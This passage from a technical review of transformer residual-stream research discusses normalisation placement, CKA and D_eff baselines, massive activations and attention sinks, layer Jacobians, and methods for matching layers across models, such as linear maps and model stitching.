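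Figliolia and Millidge compared this design with their standard models at five depths, from 18 to 40 layers. Every model had 900 million parameters, with 150 million used per token, and trained on 50 billion tokens. In the 18-layer pair, the norm-agnostic stream was about 120 times shorter than the standard one. The average αm was nearly the same in every layer, although α started at 1/√l, which favours early layers. The norm-agnostic models had a lower training loss at all five depths, and the gap widened with depth.

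This supports the view that a growing stream limits what late layers can do. But the new design also centres each output and adds the input-dependent factor m, so more even contributions may not be the only cause of the improvement. Better results also don't require a shorter stream, as Srivastava and Kanan's modified network showed.

### Controlled experiments can still disagree

Training several designs on the same data removes many differences between models, but the ranking of the designs can still depend on the training recipe. Srivastava and Kanan trained 1.3-billion-parameter models and tested them on eight tasks. Average accuracy was 51.6% with peri-norm and 48.0% with pre-norm, while post-norm did not converge well. Trochelmann and colleagues found that pre-norm did better than peri-norm. Their best runs reached a perplexity of 20.2 with pre-norm, 21.4 with peri-norm and 24.8 with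 post-norm.

Both groups tuned the learning rate for each placement, although at this size Srivastava and Kanan extrapolated theirs from smaller models. The groups used different texts and training settings. In their pre-norm baseline, Trochelmann and colleagues also follow GPT-2 in multiplying each sublayer's initial output weights by 1/√(2L), where L is the number of layers, which limits how fast the stream grows at the start of training. The two pre-norm baselines therefore differ in strength. Post-norm came last in both studies, which agrees with Everett's results on trainability.

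Trochelmann and colleagues trace the difficulty to the backward pass, in which the training signal travels from the last layer to the first. In pre-norm and peri-norm, the skip connection carries this signal back unchanged. In post-norm, the signal must pass through every normalisation, and each can multiply it by at most the largest learned scale divided by the standard deviation of the summed stream. With a scale of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, at most half the signal gets through. They then penalised large variance during training, made the sublayer outputs smaller and added a second normalisation. With these changes, their post-norm model reached a perplexity of 19.1, better than their pre-norm baseline. Post-norm can therefore be competitive, but only with changes that also alter how much each sublayer contributes.

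### What released models can and cannot show

Comparisons of released models cover larger systems, but those models differ in data, size, tokenizer and learning rate as well as in the placement of the normalisation. *DepthBench* used the same learning rate for every model in its angle comparison, because the rate significantly changes the learned representations. Two released pre-norm models could therefore have different angle curves just because their learning rates differed.

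Srivastava and Kanan's survey of learned normalisation scales, or gains, covers twelve pre-norm models, two peri-norm models (Gemma 2 9B and GLM-4 9B) and two output-norm models (OLMo-2 7B and 13B). MLP gains tend to change with depth in most of the pre-norm models and in all four of the others. In the peri-norm models, the effect is stronger for the gains at the MLP's output, which rise almost steadily from layer to layer.

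The same rise in gain has different effects in the two positions. An output gain multiplies the contribution directly, so doubling every output gain doubles the vector that enters the stream. An input gain scales the sublayer's input. In the gated MLPs of Llama and Qwen, which multiply two projections of the input together, doubling the input can roughly quadruple the output. Plotting Llama's input gains next to OLMo-2's output gains would therefore compare quantities that affect the output differently. In Gemma 2, the gain is 1 + γ, where γ is the stored value, so plotting the stored values would understate each gain by 1.

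Srivastava and Kanan also report that the gains rotate with depth. In Llama 2 7B, the gain vectors of successive MLPs trace an arc of about 143 degrees. This angle comes from a two-dimensional projection that only approximately preserves distances between the vectors, so it is not the actual angle between the first and last gain vectors. About 99% of the entries follow nearly the same curve through the layers, and the rotation comes from the remaining 1%. Most of the change is thus a single scale factor per layer, which might only offset the growth of the stream.

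The survey includes only two models for each of the less common normalisation placements, so it cannot separate the effect of placement from that of model family. It does show that rising gains also occur without pre-norm. Finding out how placement changes the gains would require comparing models that differ only in placement.

### Raw or normalised stream vectors?

The stream has already been normalised when researchers read it in a post-norm model such as BERT, but not in a pre-norm model such as GPT-2. Researchers comparing the two must therefore either accept this difference or normalise GPT-2's vectors first. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this choice matters for probes, which are small models trained to read a property from the stream.

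Their probe multiplies the difference between two words' stream vectors by a matrix, which is trained so that the squared length of the result matches the number of steps between the words in the sentence's grammatical tree. The probe can absorb most of LayerNorm, because the shift β cancels when one vector is subtracted from the other, and the matrix can reproduce the scale γ and the subtraction of the mean. But it cannot reproduce the division by the standard deviation σ, which differs from word to word. If two words' stream vectors point in the same direction and have lengths 10 and 30, the raw vectors are 20 apart, but the normalised vectors coincide.

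Normalising the vectors made little difference in GPT-2 small. The best probe recovered 77.6% of the connections in the trees from raw vectors and 77.4% from normalised ones. Across all measured locations in the network, normalised vectors scored 0.5 percentage points lower on average. The difference exceeded 1.5 percentage points only at the deepest locations, where the norm of the residual stream grows sharply.

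The test covers one small model and one kind of information, which depends more on direction than on length. Vigneaux and colleagues' result suggests that either reading is adequate for similar probes through most of the network. The result does not extend to stream norms or growth factors, which normalisation removes by design. Both readings are worth reporting near the end of a pre-norm model, because a difference from a post-norm model there could come from the reading alone.

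## Which patterns come from the architecture or from a few unusual tokens?

A pattern can appear in many trained models without being learned. Adding many vectors to one stream makes its successive states similar whatever the vectors contain, and one token with a very long stream vector can dominate an average over hundreds of tokens. Researchers separate these effects from learned ones by calculating what accumulation alone would produce, repeating measurements on models with random weights, and limiting the influence of the first token.

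### Comparing two layers with CKA

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether two layers arrange the same texts in the same way. The researcher runs n passages through the model and takes one vector per passage at each layer. These vectors form the rows of a matrix H for one layer and H′ for the other. After subtracting the mean from every column,

CKA(H, H′) = ‖H′ᵀH‖² / (‖HᵀH‖ ‖H′ᵀH′‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. The same number comes from a calculation that is easier to picture. For each layer, make a table with the dot product of every pair of passages. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, treated as long vectors.

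Suppose one layer places four passages at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). If another layer rotates all four by 90 degrees, or moves them ten times further from the origin, the CKA between the two layers is still 1. If it stretches them threefold along one axis, CKA falls to 0.78.

CKA does not detect a layer that only rotates the stream, and centring removes any vector that a layer adds equally to every passage. Directions along which the passages spread widely also count far more than others. Suppose two layers share one direction but not a second, and the passages spread ten times as widely along the shared direction. CKA between the two layers is then 0.9999.

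### From CKA to D_eff

Gahtan and colleagues combine the CKA values for all pairs of layers into one number, D_eff. With ϱ(k) for the average CKA between layers that are k apart, and L for the number of layers,

D_eff = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ϱ(k)), summed over k = 1, …, L − 1

With the weights in this formula, D_eff equals 1 divided by the average CKA over all L² pairs of layers, including each layer paired with itself. D_eff is 1 if all layers have the same arrangement and L if no two layers have anything in common. If the layers form four groups of equal size, with a CKA of 1 within each group and 0 between groups, D_eff is 4.

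To interpret a measured value, one needs to know what accumulation alone would give. Suppose the stream starts at zero and every layer adds a contribution of the same size, uncorrelated with all the others across passages. The stream after layer j then contains everything that was there after an earlier layer i, plus j − i unrelated contributions, and the formula for CKA gives

CKA(hᵢ, hⱼ) = i / j

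For a fixed j, the values for all earlier layers add up to (1 + 2 + … + (j − 1)) / j = (j − 1)/2. Counting each pair in both orders and adding the L pairs of a layer with itself gives a total of L(L + 1)/2, so

D_eff = L² / (L(L + 1)/2) = 2L / (L + 1)

This reference is 1.94 for a model with 32 layers and never reaches 2, however many layers the model has.

### A small ratio does not mean wasted layers

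Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and a D_eff of 1.47, which is less than 5% of its depth. Even 32 completely unrelated contributions would give only 6%, and 64 would give 3%. The ratio falls as models get deeper because the layers' contributions are added together, whatever the layers compute, so a low ratio doesn't show that the model wastes most of its depth.

Layer-removal experiments confirm that the ratio does not measure how many layers are dispensable. Gahtan and colleagues found that skipping the four layers of Llama-3.1-8B that change the residual stream's direction least raised perplexity from 4.6 to 10.0. Skipping four layers chosen by their individual effects on D_eff raised it to more than 34,000.

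Across the sixteen models that Gahtan and colleagues studied, a lower ratio goes with a higher MMLU score, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Depth could explain this correlation, because deeper models tend to be larger and better trained, and the ratio is defined in a way that makes it lower for them. Gahtan and colleagues do not treat D_eff as a measure of ability.

### Sixteen models against the reference

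For each model, the stream vectors were averaged over all tokens in each of 10,000 passages of educational web text. The gap is the percentage by which D_eff falls short of 2L/(L + 1), so a negative gap means the states differ more than this reference value predicts.

| Family | Models | D_eff | Average CKA | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 5 | 1.08–1.34 | 0.75–0.93 | 32–44% |
| OLMo-2 | 3 | 1.12–1.18 | 0.85–0.89 | 40–41% |
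| Pythia | 5 | 1.23–1.46 | 0.68–0.81 | 23–28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 1.47 | 0.68 | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 1.54 | 0.65 | 21% |
| Gemma-3-12b | 1 | 2.30 | 0.43 | −18% |

D_eff cannot fall below 1, so the gap of a 32-layer model cannot exceed 48%. The states of the smaller Qwen3.5 models and OLMo-2 are therefore nearly as similar as possible.

The gaps cluster by family, which Gahtan and colleagues take as a sign that design and training choices matter more than parameter count. Size also matters, though. The gap is 41–44% in the four smaller Qwen3.5 models and 32% in the largest, which has twice as many layers as any of the others.

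### What produces the gap

Real contributions differ in size, and the stream does not start at zero. To test whether this explains the gap, Gahtan and colleagues calculated matched references, which replace the simple assumptions with values measured in each model. If contribution i has size sᵢ (the norm of its covariance across passages) and the contributions are otherwise alike and uncorrelated, then

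CKA(hᵢ, hⱼ) = (s₁ + … + sᵢ) / (s₁ + … + sⱼ)

If every layer contributes equally, the states after layers 16 and 17 have a CKA of 16/17, or 0.94. If layer 17 contributed as much as everything before it, the CKA would be 0.5. Large contributions from late layers therefore make the states more distinct and raise the reference.

Matching the sizes raises the reference for Llama-3.1-8B from 1.94 to about 2.5, and for Gemma-3-12b from 1.96 to about 4.5. All sixteen models, including Gemma, then fall 17–77% below their reference. Accounting for the initial state hardly changes these numbers. Therefore, neither the sizes nor the initial state can explain why most models are below the original reference.

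When the calculation also includes the measured similarity between contributions, the result reverses. Every model is now above its reference, by at most 9% in OLMo-2 and the four smaller Qwen3.5 models, but by 40% in Llama-3.1-8B and 89% in Gemma-3-12b. Correlated contributions are therefore more than enough to produce the gap. This calculation uses only the average similarity at each distance between layers, so it doesn't account for which particular layers resemble each other.

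These correlations are compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that neighbouring layers of Pythia add vectors nearly at right angles. Suppose each passage has a property of strength x, and one layer adds (x, 0) while the next adds (0, x). The two contributions are at right angles for every passage, but the distances between passages are the same in both, so their CKA is 1. Gahtan and colleagues measured average CKA values of 0.60–0.85 between neighbouring contributions in six models. Layers can therefore write to different directions and still carry much of the same information about how passages differ.

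They also tested the role of the skip connection in 12-layer networks that predict the next letter of Shakespeare's text, by multiplying the existing stream by a factor γ before each addition. Lowering γ from 1 to 0.75 left the ratio of D_eff to depth at about 0.09. The ratio rose to 0.12 at γ = 0.5 and 0.27 at γ = 0.25. Weakening the skip connection this much made the states more distinct, but these small networks then learned little more than the frequency of each letter.

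### How much the first token changes the result

Averaging over tokens makes D_eff sensitive to the position-0 spike, so Gahtan and colleagues repeated the measurement with several controls. One uses only the vector at the second position. Another, token normalisation, divides each token's vector by its norm before averaging. A third removes the direction along which the passages differ most at each layer. The spike in the last column is the largest norm at the first token relative to other tokens.

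| Model | Gap, all tokens | Second token only | Token normalisation | Main direction removed | Largest spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 41% | 41% | 39% | 310× |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 33% | 42% | 35% | 203× |
| Pythia-1.4B | 26% | 14% | 42% | 37% | 25× |
| Gemma-3-12b | −17% | 42% | 34% | 31% | 11× |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41% | 16% | 44% | 39% | 3.4× |
| OLMo-2-7B | 41% | 35% | 41% | 36% | 1.5× |

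Excluding the first token raises Llama's gap from 24% to 41%, and Gemma's gap changes sign under every control. However, the control that excludes the first token keeps only the second token, which has almost no context. This may be why Qwen3.5-9B's gap falls from 41% to 16% even though its spike is small. Token normalisation keeps all tokens and also gives 41% for Llama, so the spike is a convincing explanation for Llama.

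Token normalisation also removes most of the difference between families. After it, thirteen of the sixteen models have gaps of 38–45%, and the exceptions are Gemma-3-12b and the two smallest Pythia models. Much of the clustering by family in the original measurement therefore reflects the strength of each family's spike and gives little information about how the other tokens' vectors develop.

In Llama, the start token can attend only to itself, so its vector at a given layer is identical in every passage. Centring would remove its effect on the passage averages if all passages had the same length. But the start token's spike has less weight in the average of a longer passage, so short and long passages would seem to differ even if their content were similar.

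Gemma's unusual result seems to arise during training. An untrained Gemma-3-4B has a gap of 44% and no spike. Gahtan and colleagues also switched off parts of the trained 4B, 12B and 27B models without retraining them. Removing the normalisation of sublayer outputs raised the gap to about 48% in all three, so the states became nearly identical. Removing the normalisation of queries and keys (the vectors that attention heads compare to set their weights) raised D_eff to 47–66% above the reference. Normalising queries and keys therefore seems to limit the anomaly in the trained models rather than cause it.

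### Massive activations and compression valleys

The spike consists of massive activations, which are a few entries of the stream with extremely large values. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) connects these to two other patterns. In an attention sink, most of an attention head's weight goes to the first token, whatever the text. In a compression valley, the vectors of all tokens in a prompt vary along very few directions across a range of middle layers.

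They measured all three in six models on about 7,500 GSM8K problems. In each model, the first token's norm becomes much larger than the others at a fixed layer, typically one of the first six, and the sinks and the valley begin at about the same point. Across models, the change in the first token's norm from layer to layer has an average correlation of −0.9 with the change in entropy, which they use to measure how many directions the tokens use.

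The link to compression follows from arithmetic. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. If α is the share of R that lies along the first token's direction, then the largest direction holds at least this share of the total:

p₁ ≥ (c + α) / (c + 1), with c = M / R

As with Eliasof's effective rank, a spike can produce the effect by itself. If one token has length 310 and 99 others have length 1, c is about 971, and the largest direction holds at least about 99.9% of the total squared length, whichever directions the other tokens point in. A compression valley in this measure is therefore not evidence that the model has compressed the text itself.

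To test the cause, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first MLP of Llama 3 8B adds to the first token. That token's norm then stayed within a factor of two of the other tokens' norms. Entropy stayed at 0.4–0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the share of attention heads with a sink fell from 85–100% to zero. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the spike builds up over several layers, and they had to remove the contributions from all of those layers to eliminate the compression.

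They suggest that this organises the model's work into stages, in which early layers mix information between tokens, sinks stop most of the mixing in the middle layers, and late layers refine the prediction. As evidence, they show that simple classifiers predict the answers to multiple-choice questions best from vectors at 25–75% of the depth. But they measured the ablation's effect on entropy and sinks, not on these classifiers, so it does not show that the spike makes the middle layers more useful.

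*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) studies massive activations (spikes) and attention sinks in pre-norm models, and reports that a different normalisation can suppress the spikes while the sinks remain. It attributes the sinks mainly to the dimension of the attention heads and the lengths of the training texts. So a spike can be sufficient for sinks in Llama 3 8B without being necessary in every design. OLMo-2 normalises its sublayer outputs, which might explain why its spike is only 1.5–2.7 times the ordinary norm, but Gemma-3 also normalises them and has a larger spike.

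*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that massive activations emerge abruptly within one layer and then keep a stable direction. In GPT-2 XL, by contrast, the first token's norm rises gradually over several layers. In Gemma 7B, all tokens start with large norms, and the first token stands out because the others' norms shrink. A high ratio between the first token's norm and the others' therefore does not show which of them changed.

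### Training from random weights

Repeating a measurement on random weights shows what a model's architecture and initialisation produce without learning. Gahtan and colleagues found that the ratio of D_eff to depth differs by at most 0.018 between trained and untrained models. The match looks this close partly because dividing by the depth shrinks the differences. The table converts the results for seven of their nine pairs into gaps.

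| Model | Random weights | Trained | Trained, token normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 37% | 40% | 40% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 40% | 41% | 41% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 41% | 40% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23% | 44% | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27% | 41% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 29% | 31% | 44% |

OLMo-2's gap is already large before training and barely changes during it. In Llama, training seems to make the states much more distinct, but token normalisation brings the gap back almost to its untrained value, so most of the change probably comes from the spike. In the two smaller Qwen3.5 models, training makes the states more similar, and the spike cannot explain this because the gap stays large after token normalisation. The same gap of about 41% can therefore come mainly from the architecture in one family and from training in another.

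Intermediate checkpoints are consistent with this. The gap in OLMo-2-7B stays at 40–41% from 412 billion to 3.5 trillion training tokens. In Pythia-1.4B, it falls from 44% after 2 billion tokens to 26% after 300 billion. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the spike in other Pythia models appears around training step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. A growing spike could explain the fall, since token normalisation raises the finished Pythia-1.4B's gap to 42%. Applying token normalisation to the earlier checkpoints would test this.

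The untrained results hardly depend on the random seed, but they depend on the initialisation method. If one model family starts with smaller output weights than another, their baselines will differ even when their layers have the same structure.

### How layers respond to small changes

D_eff compares the states that the stream passes through. A Jacobian instead describes how a layer's output responds to small changes in its input:

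J = ∂hₗ₊₁ / ∂hₗ

The Jacobian is a matrix with one row for each output entry and one column for each input entry. If the number in row 3, column 5 is 2, then raising input entry 5 by 0.01 raises output entry 3 by about 0.02. As in Everett's analysis, the skip connection contributes the identity matrix I. Here, however, J stands for the whole layer and R for the response of its sublayers, so J = I + R.

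In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) calculated Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They used the last token of each of 1,000 samples from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They also analysed OLMo before its first training step, when it had the same architecture but random weights.

In Llama, the ratio ‖R‖ / ‖J‖ falls from 0.96 in early layers to 0.52 in late ones. If R and I are at right angles as matrices, the sublayers' response (R) is about 3.6 times as large as the skip connection's (I) at the start and 0.6 times as large near the end. Late layers therefore pass small changes in their input mostly through the skip connection, which agrees with the smaller relative norms that Csordás and colleagues found in the second half of Llama models.

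Self-alignment measures how much a layer keeps changes in the same directions. It compares the 64 input directions to which the layer responds most strongly with the 64 output directions in which those responses appear. It is 1 if the two sets span the same space and about 0.016 for random sets in a stream of 4,096 entries. In Llama, it rises from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29. For R alone, it never exceeds about 0.2, so the rise comes mainly from the growing weight of the skip connection.

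The untrained OLMo model shows which of these patterns need training.

| Measure in OLMo 3 7B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Self-alignment, early layers | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Self-alignment, middle layers | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Self-alignment, late layers | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Effective rank of the whole stack's response | about 326 | about 42 |
| Overlap between one layer's main output directions and the next layer's main input directions, relative to chance | 1.0 | 2.0 |
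| Layers in which entries that link several groups have larger effects | 0 of 32 | 24 of 32 |

Late layers have high self-alignment even before training. Training lowers self-alignment in all layers, most in the middle ones, which produces a much longer gradual rise with depth. The numbers support the more cautious explanation in the study's results, that this gradient comes from both architecture and training, over the abstract's description of it as learned.

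Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the average Jacobians of all layers to get the whole stack's response to small changes at the first layer. In trained Llama, this product has an effective rank of 6.7, so the changes reach the end mostly along about seven directions. In OLMo, they report that training lowers the effective rank by two orders of magnitude, but the trained and untrained values in the table differ by a factor of about eight. The multi-layer calculation keeps only 512 directions, so the untrained value may be too low and the real difference larger.

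They then changed the Jacobians of trained Llama to preserve each layer's eigenvalues but remove the part that passes changes from one of the layer's characteristic directions to another. This raised the effective rank from 7 to 45, while the same change had almost no effect in untrained OLMo. Training therefore created interactions that narrow the response, although 45 directions out of 4,096 is still very few.

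The last row of the table concerns groups of stream entries whose values rise and fall together. In all 32 layers of the untrained model, such groups explained the Jacobians better than random groups did. Finding them in a trained model is therefore not evidence that the model learned them. Training added only the larger effect of entries that link several groups.

Fernando and Guitchounts ran each layer on one token without its context, so every attention head gave that token a weight of 1. In a normal run, a head with an attention sink gives the current token very little weight. Their Jacobians may therefore overstate how strongly attention responds to the current token, and they leave out all influence from other tokens.

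### What the choice of text and tokens can hide

The studies also differ in which tokens they measure and how they combine them.

| Study | Sample | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Csordás and colleagues | 10 math problems | rare cases and behaviour on other kinds of text |
| Fernando and Guitchounts | last token of 1,000 Wikipedia samples | the first token and differences between positions |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | about 7,500 math problems, entropy over all tokens | the arrangement of ordinary tokens when the first one is very long |
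| Gahtan and colleagues | 10,000 web passages, one average vector each | changes that cancel out within a passage |
| Lad and colleagues | a million tokens of mixed text | small groups of tokens that differ from the average |

Averaging vectors loses more information than averaging measurements of them. If two tokens have the vectors (1, 2) and (1, −2), and a layer changes them to (1, 5) and (1, −5), their average stays at (1, 0). Measuring the size of each token's change first and then averaging the sizes would show a large change.

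The kind of text seems to matter less for the spike. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues got very similar results from 5,000 samples each of code, web prose and harder math. To find out whether the kind of text affects the Jacobians, someone would have to recalculate them on other text.

A larger sample does not correct for the choice of tokens. Gahtan and colleagues resampled their 10,000 passages 100 times, and both ends of the 95% interval for Llama-3.1-8B corresponded to a gap of about 24%. Token normalisation raised that gap to 41%.

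## How can the layers of two different models be matched?

Comparing two models requires deciding which layer of one corresponds to which layer of the other. Researchers match layers by their position, by how similarly they arrange their representations of the same texts, or by learning a map from one model's residual stream to the other's.

### Why coordinate 17 has no counterpart

The Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters have residual streams of 2,304 and 3,584 entries, so matching entries one to one would leave 1,280 entries of the larger stream unmatched. Even when two streams have the same width, entry 17 of one model has no counterpart in the other, because the axes of the stream are arbitrary and each training run starts from different random weights.

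*From Charts to Atlas* (2023) describes earlier work by Moschella and colleagues, who claim that chance differences in training often change a model's representations only in ways that preserve angles, such as a rotation. Models of different sizes or families can also differ in other ways.

### Matching by position or by geometry

The simplest way to match layers is by relative depth, which pairs layer 14 of a 28-layer model with layer 24 of a 48-layer model. Researchers can then compare summary numbers such as relative norm or alignment. The models don't need to share a tokenizer or width, but the method assumes that layers at the same relative depth serve similar functions. That assumption can fail near the end of the network. In Qwen2.5, for instance, matching layers by the number remaining fits the logit-lens overlap better than matching them by relative depth.

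To match layers with CKA, a researcher runs both models on the same passages, calculates CKA for every pair of layers, and looks for the highest values. The models can have different widths because CKA compares dot products between passages, not coordinates. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) describes a test of this method by Kornblith and colleagues, who compared networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. CKA reliably matched each layer to its counterpart, while several other scores did not. The correct matches were known in that test, since layer 5 of one network should match layer 5 of another, but they are not known for a Llama and a Qwen model.

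### How CKA can mislead

As in comparisons within one model, a few directions with high variance can determine the score. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves that CKA depends on the square of a direction's variance, whereas a related score depends on the variance itself. In *Geometric Stability* (2026), removing the first direction from synthetic data whose singular values fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on lowered CKA with the original data from 1 to 0.273. That direction accounts for about 60% of the variance but over 90% of the sum of squared variances.

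The reverse test removes the smallest directions first. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) applied it to the last layer of BERT. CKA did not change detectably until 97% of the directions were gone. By then, a probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%). Two models could therefore have a CKA near 1 because they share a few dominant directions, yet still differ in much of the information a probe can read.

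CKA can also be low for models that contain the same information. Suppose two independent features a and b vary equally across passages. One model stores them as (10a, b) and the other as (a, 10b). A linear map converts one into the other exactly, but their CKA is 0.02. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that networks computing the same function can have a linear CKA that approaches 0. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that two models can rank all distances between inputs identically and still fall below a CKA threshold.

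Small samples cause a different error. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the CKA of two unrelated random matrices. For widths d₁ and d₂ and n passages, it simplifies to

CKA ≈ √( d₁/(d₁ + n + 1) × d₂/(d₂ + n + 1) )

Random numbers with the two Gemma widths would have a CKA of 0.74 on 1,000 passages, 0.22 on 10,000 and 0.03 on 100,000. The bias is smaller for real activations because they concentrate in fewer directions. Gahtan and colleagues used 10,000 passages and got nearly identical results within single models with an unbiased version of CKA.

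Murphy and colleagues tested the bias in comparisons between image networks and human brain recordings. Shuffling the recordings so that they no longer matched the images hardly lowered the ordinary CKA. The debiased version, which can range from −1 to 1, correctly fell to about zero.

### Searching many layer pairs

Picking the best match from many pairs of layers inflates the score further. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the highest of many chance similarities is larger than a typical one, so deeper models can seem more alike merely because they have more pairs of layers to compare. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while a 28-layer and a 48-layer model have 1,344.

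Their correction repeats the whole search on shuffled data:

1. Calculate the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the passages of one model, so that passage 1 in one model is paired with, say, passage 730 in the other.
3. Search all pairs again and keep the highest score.
4. Repeat this many times, and count how often the shuffled maximum reaches the real one.

If the maximum from shuffled data never reaches the real maximum in 199 shuffles, the p-value is 1/200, or 0.005. A real maximum of 0.6 would mean little if shuffled data often gave 0.58.

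Gröger and colleagues used this correction to re-examine the claim that neural networks become more similar as they grow, even when some process images and others text. The trend largely disappeared for scores such as CKA, but agreement about which inputs are nearest neighbours remained. A neighbour score measures the overlap between the k passages nearest to each passage in one model and the k nearest in the other. For n passages, its chance level is k/(n − 1), about 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,000 passages, and does not depend on the model's width.

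### A linear map for every pair of layers

A learned map tests whether one model's stream can predict the other's. Csordás and colleagues trained a linear map from every layer of Qwen2.5 1.5B to every layer of Qwen2.5 14B. With 28 and 48 layers, this takes 1,344 maps, and the training used 80 GPU-days. For layer m of the small model and layer l of the large one, they measured

relative error = ‖hₗ(14B) − fₘₗ(hₘ(1.5B))‖ / ‖hₗ(14B)‖

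where fₘₗ is the map for that pair. If the large model's vector is (10, 0) and the map predicts (9, 1), the error is 0.14.

The two models need the same tokenizer, because each training example pairs the two models' vectors for the same token. Csordás and colleagues also wanted models trained independently, because a good match could otherwise come from distillation, in which one model learns to imitate the other. They chose Qwen2.5 over the newer Qwen 3 because both models had to fit on one GPU, and the small Qwen2.5 models differ more in depth.

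A plot of the errors for all pairs of layers shows a diagonal pattern. Layers at the same relative depth predict each other best, although some ranges of layers are easier to predict than others. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model is more likely a "stretched out" version of the smaller one than a model that does entirely new computations.

### Does the deeper model do the same computation?

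The diagonal supports matching these two models by relative depth, but it is weaker evidence that they compute in the same way. A linear map can fit well whenever both streams contain the same information, however each model obtained it. For example, a map can connect two streams that both contain "56" as the answer to 7 × 8, even if one model recalled it and the other worked it out by repeated addition.

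Some of the diagonal would appear in almost any pair of language models, because every stream starts with information about the current token and ends with a prediction of the next one. Early layers should therefore match early layers, and late layers should match late ones. The result also can't distinguish between the accounts of depth that Liu and colleagues call smooth refinement and ensemble averaging, since both would produce a diagonal.

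New computation in the larger model could also be too small to notice in the relative error. If the 14B model solves a problem that the 1.5B model can't, and adds the answer as a vector of length 1 to a residual stream vector of length 100, failing to predict the answer vector adds at most 0.01 to the error. The error depends on the length of the missed vector, but even a short vector can determine the 14B model's output.

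The formula can also give a small error when the map predicts only the part of the stream that is constant across tokens. If the stream is (100, 5) for half the tokens and (100, −5) for the other half, always predicting (100, 0) has an error of only 0.05, although it doesn't distinguish between the tokens. Dividing by the distance from the average vector instead would give this prediction an error of 1. However, some error is unavoidable in this experiment, because the small model's stream is narrower and the map's predictions cannot span all the dimensions of the larger stream.

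Both models also come from the same developer and model series, so similar training data and methods may explain part of the match. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one pair. It would help to repeat the experiment with two models that share a tokenizer but come from different developers, and to map from the large model to the small one.

### Model stitching

Stitching tests whether the second model can use the mapped vectors. According to *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), Lenc and Vedaldi introduced trainable stitching layers in 2015. Bansal and Nakkiran (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, freeze two trained networks, connect the lower layers of one to the upper layers of the other, and train only a simple layer between them. In the notation used here, the computation is

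text → layers 1 to m of model A → map → layers l + 1 to the end of model B → prediction

This is stricter than measuring the error of the map, because model B's remaining layers determine which errors matter. A map with a relative error of 0.02 fails if the error lies in a direction the prediction depends on, while a map with an error of 0.3 can succeed if the difference doesn't affect the later layers' output.

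The test is strict only if the map does not learn the task itself. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) distinguishes two ways of training the map. Direct matching trains it to produce vectors that resemble model B's own. Task-loss matching trains it to make the final output correct, so the mapped vectors can be ones that model B never produces.

Experiments on image networks show why this freedom is a problem. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) reached high accuracy even when they connected a late layer of one network to a much earlier layer of another. They suspect that the maps found different representations that happened to give similar results. In a more extreme case from *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), feeding features from a network trained on everyday objects into the highest layers of a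 face-recognition network with random weights reduced relative accuracy by only 3%. Any stitching result therefore needs a comparison with an untrained receiving network.

### Stitching language models

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, stitched pairs of models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. For each pair, they trained two affine maps at once, one in each direction. An affine map multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant vector. The maps learned to match activations on 180,000 samples of web text, and a penalty encouraged them to undo each other. The researchers then tested the maps by measuring next-token loss on new text, although they had not trained the maps directly to reduce that loss.

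| Pair, with the layers joined | Small model alone | Large model alone | Small into large | Large into small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M (3) and 160M (4) | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small (6) and medium (10) | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B (20) and 9B (33) | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe the stitched losses as close to those of the original models. This description fits GPT-2 small stitched into medium, which does about as well as GPT-2 small alone, but it fits Gemma less well. Gemma's loss rises from 2.36 to 3.28, which multiplies perplexity by about 2.5, and the stitched model is worse than either original.

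Mapping activations from the large model into the small one never improved the small model. Bansal and Nakkiran, however, had found that image features from better networks could improve weaker networks. The training method may explain the difference in results, because a map trained to reproduce the small model's own activations can at best match that model's loss.

Mapping a vector up to the larger model and back down was almost lossless, with Gemma 2B going from 2.52 to 2.53. This is only weak evidence that the models are similar, because none of the larger model's layers run during the round trip and the training rewarded maps that undo each other.

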